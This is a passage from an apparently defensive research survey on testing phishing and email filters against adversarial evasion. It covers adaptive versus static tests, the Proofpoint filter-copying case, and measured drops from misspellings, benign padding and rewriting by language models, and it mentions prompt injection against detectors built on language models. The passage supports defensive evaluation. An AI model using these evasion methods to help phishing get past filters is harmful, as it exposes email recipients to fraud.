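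Feature edits can still set a limit on what a real attacker could achieve. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can evade a classifier only if an evasive list of features exists. If a search tries every permitted list and none evades, no real attack on that item exists either. Allagan and colleagues ran such an exact search on their table of phishing-website features. If their rules allowed every change a phisher could make, real phishers would do no better than the simulated one. An exhaustive feature-space test therefore gives a pessimistic estimate of detection under attack, while a test with real emails gives an optimistic one. However, few email filters have features simple enough for an exhaustive search.

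### How a synonym swap can ruin the lure

A delivery scam might read, "Your parcel is waiting at our depot. Please confirm your address today." A program that swaps words for synonyms until a word-counting filter stops flagging the message might produce "Your bundle is loitering at our depot. Please ratify your speech today." The suspicious words are gone, and an automated test would record an evasion. But the new message would defraud no one, because readers wouldn't know what to do.

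A fluent rewrite could say that the driver couldn't find the house and ask the reader to check the delivery details. This changes nearly every word but keeps the request, whereas the ruined version changes only four words, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a lure still works. Limits on the size of a change come from research on images, where small pixel changes leave the picture looking the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that small changes aren't always the right restriction, and that altered malware, for example, only has to keep its malicious behaviour.

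A tester can check some of the conditions automatically by sending the message to a test account, displaying it and following its link, but normally needs people to judge whether it would persuade anyone. The tester can, for example, mix original, altered and legitimate messages, hide which is which, and ask judges what each sender wants and whether they would believe the message. An altered message passes if it persuades about as many judges as its original.

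Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most participants, while others were easy to recognise. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, also studied how users perceive altered pages. Evidently, a page can evade a detector without deceiving people, even when criminals made it.

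The measured detection rate depends on how the tester counts altered messages that judges reject as unconvincing. Suppose a filter flags 100 phishing messages, 30 of them get through after alteration, and the judges reject 12 of those 30. The attacker has found a usable evasion for only 18 messages, so detection under attack is 82%, not 70%. Leaving out the 12 would give 70 out of 88, or about 80%, which is also too low because the filter caught the originals. The tester should also report how strict the judges were, because a clumsy message that fools one reader in a thousand can be profitable for a bulk phisher but not for a fraudster with a single target.

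Language models can judge far more messages than people can. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) examined how well such judges withstand manipulation and concluded that they are not yet reliable, even though it did not test attackers who fully knew the judge's defences. Newer models may be better judges, but an automated attack that keeps rewriting a message until the judge approves may still produce text that would puzzle a person. A separate judge that the attack never consults would reduce this problem, and people should still check a random sample.

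### Why a static attack set gives only an upper bound

Let $A_B(x)$ be the set of all usable alterations of message $x$ that cost no more than budget $B$, including leaving it alone, and let $d(x')$ be 1 if the filter flags $x'$ and 0 if it doesn't. Detection under the best possible attack on $n$ messages is

$$D_B^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in A_B(x_i)} d(x').$$

A static attack set, such as SE Labs' prepared emails, contains only one or a few of the alterations in each $A_B(x_i)$. The minimum over a few alterations can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the static test gives a detection rate at or above $D_B^{*}$. A filter that catches 95% of a static set might catch 90% or 5% under the best attack within the same budget.

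An adaptive attack, which the tester designs for a particular filter or adjusts in response to it, also gives only an upper bound on robustness, though usually a tighter one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a failed attack is only some evidence of that. They consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

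A static set of usable attacks is still valuable to a buyer and takes little effort to run. If a filter catches only half of the set, it would catch at most half of those messages under the best attack. A static set can also show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. It can't support a claim of robustness, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) draws the same conclusion about defences for language models.

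### Defences that failed against tailored attacks

Research on image classifiers shows how misleading a weak test can be. Many attacks on these models use the gradient, which measures how the model's score changes with a small change to each pixel. An attacker can follow the gradient repeatedly to find a change that makes the model misclassify the picture.

Some defences stopped a standard attack only by making the gradient useless, although evasive images still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with approximations and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits that each defence's creators had set. One defence, which cleaned up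 each image before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. The tailored attack reduced that to 9%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose creators tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they selected. Many creators had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were mostly simpler than the ones the creators had tried.

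Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked against all 13 defences. That conclusion predates AI agents that can read a paper, study its code and run experiments, so it may no longer hold. Whether a person or an AI agent designs the attack, it still has to fit the defence.

The size of these failures doesn't carry over to email, because an attacker can adjust every pixel of an image independently, while a fraudster has to write a message that makes sense. But an email vendor could just as easily make the same testing mistake by trying a few standard rewrites, seeing the filter catch them and calling it robust.

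### How to run an adaptive test

The recommendations from this research translate into a procedure for email:

1. State the threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, a fraudster wants a fake invoice to reach an accounts clerk's inbox, knows which filter the company uses, and can change the wording, the attachment and the sending domain.
2. Fix the budget before starting, including the permitted edits, the number of test messages and the hours of human work.
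3. Say what feedback the attacker gets. It might be the filter's numerical score, the folder where the message ended up, or nothing.
4. Tailor the attack. Work out which parts of the filter its verdict depends on, and aim at those.
5. Try several different attacks, including crude ones.
6. For each message, keep the result that is worst for the filter.
7. Search harder within the permitted edits until detection stops falling.

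Carlini and colleagues advise against assuming that the attacker doesn't know how a filter works. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, such as a password, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The general design of a filter that thousands of companies use meets neither condition.

Unequal testing budgets can reverse a comparison. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) criticise studies that report a new attack beating earlier ones when the attacks were run under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model. The same problem would arise if a tester spent a week on one filter and an afternoon on another. Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on computing power, since slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust. Their objection is right for work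 done on the attacker's own computer. A limit on test messages is more reasonable, because every message that reaches a live filter gives the vendor a chance to notice the attack.

Keeping the worst result for each message across several attacks can lower the measured detection rate substantially. Suppose one attack gets 20 of 100 messages past a filter and another gets 25 past, with 10 messages in common. The better attack alone leaves detection at 75%, but an attacker who could use both would get 35 messages through, leaving detection at 65%. The tester must then count the effort spent on both attacks. If each used 50 attempts per message, the 65% should be reported as the detection rate at 100 attempts per message.

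The final step is to separate the edits an attacker may make from the effort spent searching for them. Allowing more edits should lower detection, and the security evaluation curve shows by how much. If the allowed edits stay the same, more searching should eventually stop lowering detection. If detection is still falling when the search ends, the tester has measured the limits of the search more than those of the filter. Where the threat model restricts the number of test messages, the tester can't keep searching until detection levels off and should instead report detection at several message limits.

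Athalye and colleagues also suggest checking for a broken attack by removing the limit on changes, after which any classifier should fail. For email, the tester could replace the whole message with ordinary business correspondence. If the filter still blocks it, something else in the test may be responsible, such as the sending server's reputation.

The tester should also resend successful messages, because filters can be inconsistent. Suppose a filter lets through any given phishing message 1% of the time by chance. An attacker who sent 100 versions would have about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of getting at least one through, without learning anything about how to evade the filter. Resending would show that the version that got through still fails 99 times out of 100. Athalye and colleagues applied a similar check to randomised defences by counting an attack as successful only if it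 worked ten times out of ten.

### What changed when researchers corrected the tests

Detectors of phishing pages provide a direct example of these mistakes in security research. A reference-based detector looks for a well-known company's logo on a web page and checks whether the page's address belongs to that company. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, reviewed four such detectors and found three common problems in how their creators had tested them, each affecting three of the four:

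- The detector hid its gradients. Its creators rounded the model's internal values into steps, which stopped standard attacks, and treated this as a defence.
- The attacks were weak. Some were old methods that researchers already knew to be inferior, and one creator's implementation contained an error. A correct version of that attack reduced robustness from some to none.
- The creators tested individual models but not the whole detector.

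Roh and colleagues corrected the tests for two of the detectors, PhishIntention and DynaPhish, which share their main components. They ignored the rounding when calculating gradients and designed a separate attack for each component. The attack on the model that finds logos and forms stopped it from finding anything in 95.6% of screenshots. The attacks on the logo matcher and on the model that recognises login pages succeeded 87.9% and 84.1% of the time. Earlier tests with the rounding in place had reported success rates of about zero.

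The success of the attack on the object finder also depended on the number of rounds of adjustment. It succeeded on 47.6% of screenshots after 100 rounds and on 94.8% after 400. Another 400 rounds added less than a percentage point. A tester who stopped at 100 would have concluded that the model withstood the attack about half the time.

Roh and colleagues then attacked DynaPhish's detection process as a whole:

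| Attack | Phishing pages | Detected before | Detected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide logos and forms from the object finder | 5,000 | 76% | 3% |
| Fool the logo matcher and the login-page model | 2,000 | 78% | 33% |
| Cover half of the logo with a white block | 1,963 | 79% | 48% |

Roh and colleagues report a 67.3% success rate for the attack on two models at once, but that includes 446 pages that DynaPhish had missed before anyone altered them. DynaPhish originally detected 1,554 pages, and the attack reduced that number by a net 900, or about 58%. Testing the components alone would have exaggerated the effect of this attack, whereas hiding the logos and forms defeated almost the whole system. A tester can't infer from the parts alone that the whole detector is robust or that it is weak.

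Covering half of the logo required no knowledge of the detector or feedback from it. Smaller blocks did less damage, and most left detection between 74% and 78%. But nobody checked whether victims would trust a page with half its logo missing, so the 48% may include some pages that would no longer deceive people. The original phishing sites had also gone offline, so Roh and colleagues worked from saved screenshots and left out some of DynaPhish's interaction with live pages. Their end-to-end sample contained no legitimate pages, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, and they tested no commercial detector.

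They also tried a simple defence, blurring each image slightly before analysing it, which raised detection on adversarially altered logos from 1.5% to 72.9%. This is promising but not yet evidence of robustness, because the attack images came from the earlier experiment and were made without accounting for the blur. Athalye and colleagues advise repeating the adaptive attack whenever a defence changes, and an attacker could easily include blurring in the calculation.

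### How researchers copied a commercial email filter

The choice of feedback in an adaptive test matters in practice, as the case of Proofpoint's email filter shows. The filter used to write numerical scores into the headers of messages. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected these scores and used them to train a model that imitated the filter (*Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, 2019). They could then study the copy as closely as they liked without sending Proofpoint any more messages.

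The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's database of software flaws, lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) says that an attacker could use insights from such a copy to write emails that receive better scores. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used what they had learned to get past the live system. The public descriptions don't give detection rates before and after the attack, so we can't tell how well the method worked.

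INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. That score is for the software vulnerability and doesn't measure how much more fraud a filter would let through once copied. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends making numerical outputs less precise and limiting the number of queries, which both make a model harder to copy.

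A test of such a filter should therefore give the attacker whatever the product reveals to ordinary senders and recipients. If headers contain a score, the attacker should see it. If the vendor later hides the score, a new test can measure how much that helps. An attacker who sees only whether a message arrived can still collect examples and build a copy of the filter, but will probably need more examples because each one contains less information.

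### Do real attackers behave like this?

Many practitioners doubt that this research describes real criminals. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argue that academic work has drifted away from the attacks companies face. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they failed to identify any real attacker who computes gradients. The 100 evasive phishing pages that NIST cites come from one of their case studies and relied on simple image edits.

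*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or query it freely, so the practical threat comes from simple changes that require neither. Defences against gradient attacks may therefore require a lot of resources and provide little protection. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that researchers should ask whether an attack would require a larger security failure first. For instance, if a criminal must steal a vendor's model to carry out an attack, the theft is a more urgent problem for the vendor than a few emails that evade detection.

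The objection is a good reason not to treat a gradient attack as a forecast of what criminals will do. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated methods, because investigators usually can't tell from a phishing email how its sender arrived at the wording. The Proofpoint case also shows that an attacker can build an approximate copy of a filter without breaking into the vendor's systems, and can then use the copy's gradients.

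More importantly, an attack can be adaptive without gradients, as Lowd and Meek showed with a simulated spammer that used only test messages. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection the same way for malware. An attacker without gradients can try random changes and keep the best one each time. The gradient mainly indicates which changes are worth trying, so an attacker without it generally needs more attempts.

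Even changes made blindly, without any knowledge of the filter, can become adaptive over time. A criminal who sends five versions of a scam and later reuses the one that brought in money is selecting for evasion. A static set of blind changes reproduces only the first round of that process. Changes that take little effort can also be very effective. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues defeated visual phishing detectors with a simple change to how a real page loads.

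Real mail offers some evidence that attackers get past complete filters. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had evaded every security layer in place. Most belonged to small campaigns. The sample contains only messages that got through and that someone recognised, so it can't show how often evasion succeeds. It also can't show whether the senders had tested against the filters or had sent too few messages to attract attention.

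A tester who wants to predict how a classifier will handle ordinary fraud should start with an attacker who has a test account, a modest number of attempts and no access to the model. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car. A vendor can also run gradient attacks on its own models to find weaknesses that a patient outsider might eventually discover.

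Both attacks should be run against the whole product. In a MITRE ATLAS case that PromptRiskDB reproduces, real phishing pages evaded a model that recognises imitations of well-known brands, but other components of the same detection system caught them.

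## How far do email and phishing detectors degrade in experiments?

In published experiments, altering phishing emails has lowered detection rates by between less than 1 and about 90 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from how the detector represents text and how hard the attacker tried. Nearly all the experiments test a single model on the words of a message, without the sender checks and behaviour signals that a complete filter uses, so they are better evidence about types of model than about products.

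### Character edits

The easiest way to hide a word from a filter is to misspell it. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tested this against five standard kinds of classifier in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They trained each one on 24,000 phishing emails and 96,000 legitimate emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. The most accurate versions used Word2Vec, which turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. The classifier then uses the average of these lists across the whole email.

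Kulal and colleagues ran attack programs from TextAttack, an open-source library, on 498 phishing emails, with full access to the models. Each program finds the words that most affect the model's score, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters until the email passes as legitimate or the program reaches its limit. DeepWordBug, limited to 30 character edits, reduced detection by a logistic regression model from 88% to 3%, using an average of only 76 queries per email. Detection by a small neural network fell from 92% to 29%. Logistic regression still detected 81% of the emails under a gentler program that imitates typing errors, changing at most one character per word in a capped number of words.

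Word-based models are vulnerable because a misspelled word isn't in their vocabulary. These models ignored unknown words, so "acc0unt" no longer counted as evidence. But 3% probably overstates what a fraudster could achieve. The programs edited cleaned-up lists of words, averaging 31 per email, rather than the emails themselves. The successful DeepWordBug attacks on logistic regression also changed about 30% of the words, and that many misspellings in a bank's security notice would put off many readers.

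Models that read individual characters lose much less. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) combined eleven public collections into a set of 227,973 emails and trained three such models. They also used DeepWordBug to change up to 10% of the characters in each phishing email, but their attacker could see only the model's verdict. The best model, CharGRU, fell from 97.7% to 96.0% accuracy. Phishing made up about 47% of the collection, so if results on the unaltered legitimate mail stayed the same, phishing detection fell by about 3.5 percentage points.

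A character model can still use the letters the attacker didn't change, which probably explains part of the difference from Kulal and colleagues' results. The weaker attacker may explain the rest. Some of the figures are also inconsistent, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact values. The training, validation and test sets total 232,769 emails, more than the whole collection contains. For the weakest model, Chiper and Ionescu report an accuracy of 93.7% and a weighted recall of 75.8%, though these two measures are equal by definition.

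Even random errors can greatly reduce accuracy. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) reports 98.0% accuracy on a public set of 18,650 emails for DistilBERT, the small language model used in most of these studies. Accuracy fell to 94.3% with 5% of characters corrupted, 84.2% with 10%, and 54.5% with 20%.

DistilBERT's 54.5% accuracy counts errors on both phishing and legitimate mail, so it doesn't mean that about half of the phishing got through. Legitimate mail makes up 61% of the set, so a model that let everything through would have scored 61%. To score 54.5%, DistilBERT must have wrongly flagged at least a tenth of the legitimate emails. If it still caught half of the phishing, it wrongly flagged 43% of the legitimate emails.

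### Two defences against misspelling

One defence is to train on altered emails. When Sajad U P added random character errors to 30% of the training emails, accuracy at the 20% corruption level rose from 54.5% to 91.6%. Adding small worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of each word raised it to 93.2%, with no loss on clean mail. Chiper and Ionescu added altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails in their training set, and CharGRU then scored 98.6% on the altered test set.

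In both cases the test used the same kinds of edit as the training, so the models only had to recognise familiar changes. CharGRU's result is also suspect because it is higher than the model's original score on unaltered mail. Chiper and Ionescu altered only phishing emails, in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to treat misspelled mail as phishing. That would help against this attack but would make the model more likely to flag legitimate emails with typos.

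The other defence is to repair the text before classifying it. Kulal and colleagues added a spelling corrector and a tool that splits run-together words. The DeepWordBug attack had made a logistic regression model miss 431 of the 443 phishing emails it originally detected. After the repair, the model caught 406 of those 431. Across all 498 emails, it detected about 84% under attack, compared with about 16% for a model that used only ordinary text cleaning.

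However, the attack programs chose their edits without the spelling corrector in place. An attacker who could test against the whole system would keep the edits that the corrector misses, such as those that turn one real word into another. Even without adapting, a third program, TextBugger, did better against the corrector, which recovered only 232 of the program's 415 successful evasions.

On unaltered emails from later years than the training data, the repair also raised the neural network's detection rate from 90.1% to 93.1%, but the reported precision implies that false positives rose from about 3.6% of legitimate mail to 5.5%. Lowering the threshold might have had much the same effect.

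### Word substitutions

Swapping words for synonyms avoids the misspellings, but it can ruin the message in other ways. In July 2026, Ahmed and Pourmoafi published a comparison of logistic regression and DistilBERT that used 275 emails Gholampour and Verma had prepared in 2023. Four automatic programs had altered these emails, some by substituting words and others by editing characters. Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained their models on emails from six public collections totalling 82,255.

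The models still detected 87% and 91% of the altered phishing emails, but they misclassified most of the legitimate emails as phishing, so overall accuracy fell from about 99% to 64%.

Ahmed and Pourmoafi also tested both models on 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails that had not been altered to evade detection. Logistic regression caught 85% of these and DistilBERT caught 89%, slightly less than each caught of the altered emails. Unfamiliar mail alone therefore lowered detection about as much as the supposed attack did.

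Nobody had designed those alterations to beat these two models, either. Chiper and Ionescu report that Gholampour and Verma's own attacks caused some language-model classifiers to misclassify more than 70% of emails. The smaller effect in 2026 would make sense if edits that beat one model often fail against another, but the newer models also had about fourteen times as much training data.

### Padding with benign text

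In 2005, Lowd and Meek described adding innocent words to spam, a technique that still defeats some detectors. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the technique on 14,571 malicious and 14,571 legitimate emails. They added text from legitimate emails to each malicious one until the added text made up as much as 80% of the body, which makes the body five times its original length. They left the headers and links unchanged.

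They report F1, a score that combines detection and precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

They padded only the malicious mail, so a fixed filter makes the same number of false positives before and after. With $M$ malicious emails in total, the number detected is then

$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(M + FP)}{2 - F_1}.$$

The F1 of SpamBayes, an old filter that scores individual words, fell from about 0.97 to 0.024, which means it detected only about 180 of the 14,571 malicious emails (1%), compared with 92% before. The F1 of a publicly available DistilBERT model fell from 0.94 to 0.73, which corresponds to detecting about 61% of malicious emails, down from 94%.

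PhishSigma++ hardly changed, going from 0.968 to 0.958. It extracts 40 kinds of item from an email, such as the sender's domain, the real destination of a link, brand names and urgent phrases, and measures how well they match. It doesn't use the email's general wording, so an email that names a bank but comes from an unrelated domain looks suspicious however much harmless text it contains.

The comparison somewhat favors PhishSigma++, because Shang and colleagues refitted it on the padded emails but didn't refit DistilBERT or SpamBayes. Refitting can't fully explain its advantage, since they also refitted a naive Bayes model and its F1 still fell from 0.87 to 0.50. But DistilBERT might have done much better if they had refitted it too.

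Shang and colleagues also explicitly exclude adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific detector, and the obvious ones look easy. The mismatch their system relies on most often is between the sender's domain and the link's domain, which a fraudster could remove by sending the email from the same lookalike domain that hosts the fake login page. They assume the attacker doesn't control the results of authentication checks, but anyone who registers a domain can pass those checks for it. The experiment shows only that padding by itself doesn't defeat a detector that ignores most of the prose.

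Adding a few words lowers detection far less than adding pages of text. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster from Washington State University, Liu and Stirewalt inserted harmless words such as "meeting" and "thanks" into phishing emails. DistilBERT's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 95.9% when the words came at the start and to 99.0% when they came at the end. They suggest that the model is especially sensitive to early words. Another possible reason is that DistilBERT accepts only about 512 word fragments, so words added to the end of a long email may never reach it.

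### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change nearly every word of a phishing email and keep it fluent. When Liu and Stirewalt used one to rewrite phishing emails as polished professional messages, DistilBERT's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 88.0%. Missed phishing emails therefore rose fortyfold, from 3 to 120 per 1,000. The attacker could not see the detector's weights.

Liu and Stirewalt don't name the rewriting model, which they ran on their own computer, and they don't give the number of test emails or the false-positive rate. So the 88% has no confidence interval, and readers can't tell how much it depends on a weak rewriter. A better model with several attempts per email would probably degrade detection more.

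Phishing that a language model writes from scratch isn't necessarily harder to detect. Kulal and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3, both released in 2024, for phishing emails that impersonated American brands, and kept the 88 most convincing of about 300. Without the spelling corrector, their neural network caught 98% of these, compared with 90% of real phishing from recent years. Emails generated as typical phishing contain the usual signs of phishing, which rewriting is meant to remove. The sample of 88 emails is too small to support finer conclusions.

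The broadest comparison comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of phishing generated by language models that includes a benchmark of ten detectors. Five came from academic research and five were tools already in practical use, among them the open-source filters SpamAssassin, Rspamd and SpamScanner. The benchmark uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

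A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on text from language models than on human text. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Among the open-source filters, SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31, Rspamd from 0.21 to 0.19, and SpamScanner from 0.14 to 0.10. Rspamd and SpamScanner already scored low on human text, so their scores had little room to fall. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the human and machine-written emails came from different datasets, so some of the difference may not be due to who wrote them.

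A second experiment removed that problem by rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. SecureNet's score fell from 0.74 with synonym replacement to 0.46 with free rewriting, and the score of ScamLLM, another academic detector, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. SpamAssassin's score rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Different kinds of rewriting were hardest for different detectors, so a test with only one kind could easily rank detectors in the wrong order.

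The free-rewriting procedure came from Afane, Wei and colleagues, whose *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) is one of the few studies to test rewritten emails on commercial filters. They tested Gmail's spam filter and Proofpoint, as well as SpamAssassin. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) summarise the results in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, saying that detection accuracy dropped substantially for these filters and for simpler machine-learning models. Chen and colleagues list GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from 2022 and 2023, among the models used for this kind of rewriting. Language models now produce much better writing and the filters have changed too, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall today.

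Detection also depends on which language model writes the email. Chen and colleagues gave six models the same instructions for generating phishing. SecureNet detected only 7.4% of the emails from DeepSeek, while XGBoost, a much weaker detector overall, caught 87.8%. Rspamd scored between 0.25 and 0.32 on emails from DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral but exactly 0 on those from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude. A score of exactly 0 usually means a filter gave every message the same verdict.

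Chen and colleagues also compared the phishing emails that only SecureNet caught with those that PhishingV3, the best of the practical tools, caught as well. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the emails that PhishingV3 missed, and requests to log in or submit information were rarer. A conversational tone made no consistent difference. This suggests that PhishingV3 relies on explicit demands, which a rewriter can soften. Softer demands may also be less effective on victims, but the benchmark didn't measure that.

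Among emails written by people, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on measures of persuasion, such as appeals to authority. The difference largely disappeared among emails written by language models, mainly because the legitimate ones were also persuasive. A detector that uses persuasion as a warning sign will therefore become less accurate as more office workers use language models to write email, even if phishing stays the same.

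### Language models as detectors

Language models can also serve as detectors. Toth and colleagues took 3,300 real emails and had a language model write six new versions of each, varying the length and the organisations mentioned. They asked Qwen-2.5-72B (2024) and Gemini-3.1-Pro (2026), neither specially trained for the task, to label all 23,100 emails as phishing, spam or valid.

Qwen was less accurate on the new versions than on the originals, while Gemini was as accurate or up to 2 percentage points more accurate. Given only the subject and body, Qwen labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid and Gemini only 33. Qwen labelled all seven versions of 43 original phishing emails as valid, and Gemini did not do this for any email. Some of Gemini's advantage came from a greater tendency to label any email as phishing, since it also labelled 398 valid emails as phishing and Qwen only 29.

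Both models missed less phishing when they also received the sender, links and attachment names. Qwen then mistook 882 phishing emails for valid ones, and Gemini mistook 13. Gemini's false alarms on valid mail also fell, to 215. This supports the view that text-only tests understate what a detector can do, but a language model had invented much of the additional information. The model's instructions required deceptive domains in phishing emails and allowed official ones in legitimate emails. Real fraudsters sometimes write from a stolen account at the genuine company, so the domain doesn't reveal the fraud.

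Gemini's results stayed steady when a model reworded the same request, but the new versions weren't designed to avoid detection. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept revising an email until Gemini accepted it.

Small language models can be poor detectors. Chiper and Ionescu tested Llama 3.2, a 2024 model with 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 emails from their misspelling test. It labelled 77% correctly, compared with 95% for CharGRU, which has about 50,000 parameters. Llama took 7.6 seconds per email on a laptop, and CharGRU took about 0.01 seconds. Chiper and Ionescu report no result for Llama on the unaltered emails, so its errors may have had little to do with the misspelling.

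These two tests changed only the wording or spelling. A language model receives its instructions and the email together as text, so an attacker can also write instructions to the detector in the email, which is called prompt injection. Older classifiers don't follow instructions, so they don't have this weakness. A test that omits prompt injection could make a language-model detector look safer than it is.

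### Old emails and doubtful labels

Toth and colleagues point out that most of the public email collections used in these experiments date from before 2010. The collection from the makers of the SpamAssassin filter is from 2003, and a large one from a spam-filtering contest is from 2008. Many collections are missing links, attachment names or sender details, and contain corrupted characters. Nazario's phishing collection, another common source, has newer versions that include emails up to 2022.

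The way researchers combine the collections matters more than their age. They often take the phishing from one source and the legitimate mail from another. Kulal and colleagues trained on legitimate Enron emails from 1997 to 2001 and phishing emails from 2005 to 2014. A model could separate the two quite well by learning what Enron employees wrote about at the time. Arp and colleagues found the same problem in malware detection, where a model had partly learned which app store a program came from.

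Shang and colleagues' results show how much this could matter. PhishSigma++ was right at least about 99% of the time on each of the three collections that supplied only phishing or only legitimate mail. On the SpamAssassin collection, which supplied both, it detected 73% of the spam and wrongly flagged 11% of the legitimate mail. The source may not explain the whole difference, because that collection is also older and contains ordinary advertising. A detector that wrongly flags one legitimate email in nine is useless to a company, and this error rate isn't apparent from the overall accuracy of 97%.

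Labels are unreliable too. Chiper and Ionescu counted the spam in several general collections as phishing, although much spam is only advertising. Toth and colleagues found that one email in Nazario's phishing collection was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They investigated it after Gemini changed its classification from spam to valid when given the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text.

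These flaws can make a measured drop look larger or smaller. An easy test set raises the score before the attack, which makes the drop look larger. But if a model has learned to recognise Enron's mail, rewriting the phishing emails may not disturb that shortcut, and the drop will look smaller than it would on a company's real mail. Changing the dataset alone can have as large an effect as many attacks. Toth and colleagues cite work by Pajola and colleagues in which simpler models trained on the old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of machine-written emails.

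### The results side by side

The table below includes only results that give the share of phishing or other malicious mail detected, or enough information to estimate it. It omits results reported only as overall accuracy or MCC, because these measures combine missed attacks with false alarms.

| Change to the email | Detector | Attacker's access and budget | Malicious test emails | Detected before | Detected after |
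|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits (Kulal and colleagues) | Logistic regression | Full access; 30 edits | 498 | 88% | 3% |
| Character edits (Kulal and colleagues) | Neural network | Full access; 30 edits | 498 | 92% | 29% |
| Typing errors (Kulal and colleagues) | Logistic regression | Full access; one edit per word, limited words | 498 | 88% | 81% |
| Word and character changes (Ahmed and Pourmoafi) | Logistic regression | None; edits prepared in 2023 | 163 | 99%* | 87% |
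| Word and character changes (Ahmed and Pourmoafi) | DistilBERT | None; edits prepared in 2023 | 163 | 99%* | 91% |
| Benign words at the start (Liu and Stirewalt) | DistilBERT | No access to weights; budget not stated | Not stated | 99.7% | 95.9% |
| Benign text, 80% of body (Shang and colleagues) | SpamBayes | None; fixed padding | 14,571 | 92% | about 1% |
| Benign text, 80% of body (Shang and colleagues) | DistilBERT | None; fixed padding | 14,571 | 94% | about 61% |
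| Benign text, 80% of body (Shang and colleagues) | PhishSigma++, refitted | None; fixed padding | 14,571 | 96% | about 94% |
| Rewriting by a language model (Liu and Stirewalt) | DistilBERT | No access to weights; budget not stated | Not stated | 99.7% | 88.0% |

\* Measured on different emails from those in the last column.

DistilBERT appears four times in the table, with detection under attack ranging from 61% to 96%. The versions had different training data, so the attacks don't account for all of the variation, but it would still be a mistake to quote any one of these figures as DistilBERT's robustness. The table also doesn't show that character edits do more damage than rewriting, because Kulal and colleagues gave their attacker full access and let it search for edits that worked, while most of the other attackers changed each email in a fixed way.

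On unaltered mail, DistilBERT wrongly flagged about 0.7% of legitimate emails in Ahmed and Pourmoafi's test and about 6.5% in Shang and colleagues' test. Both rates are far too high for a working email filter, so the detection rates in the table would be lower at a realistic threshold.

### What carries over to commercial filters

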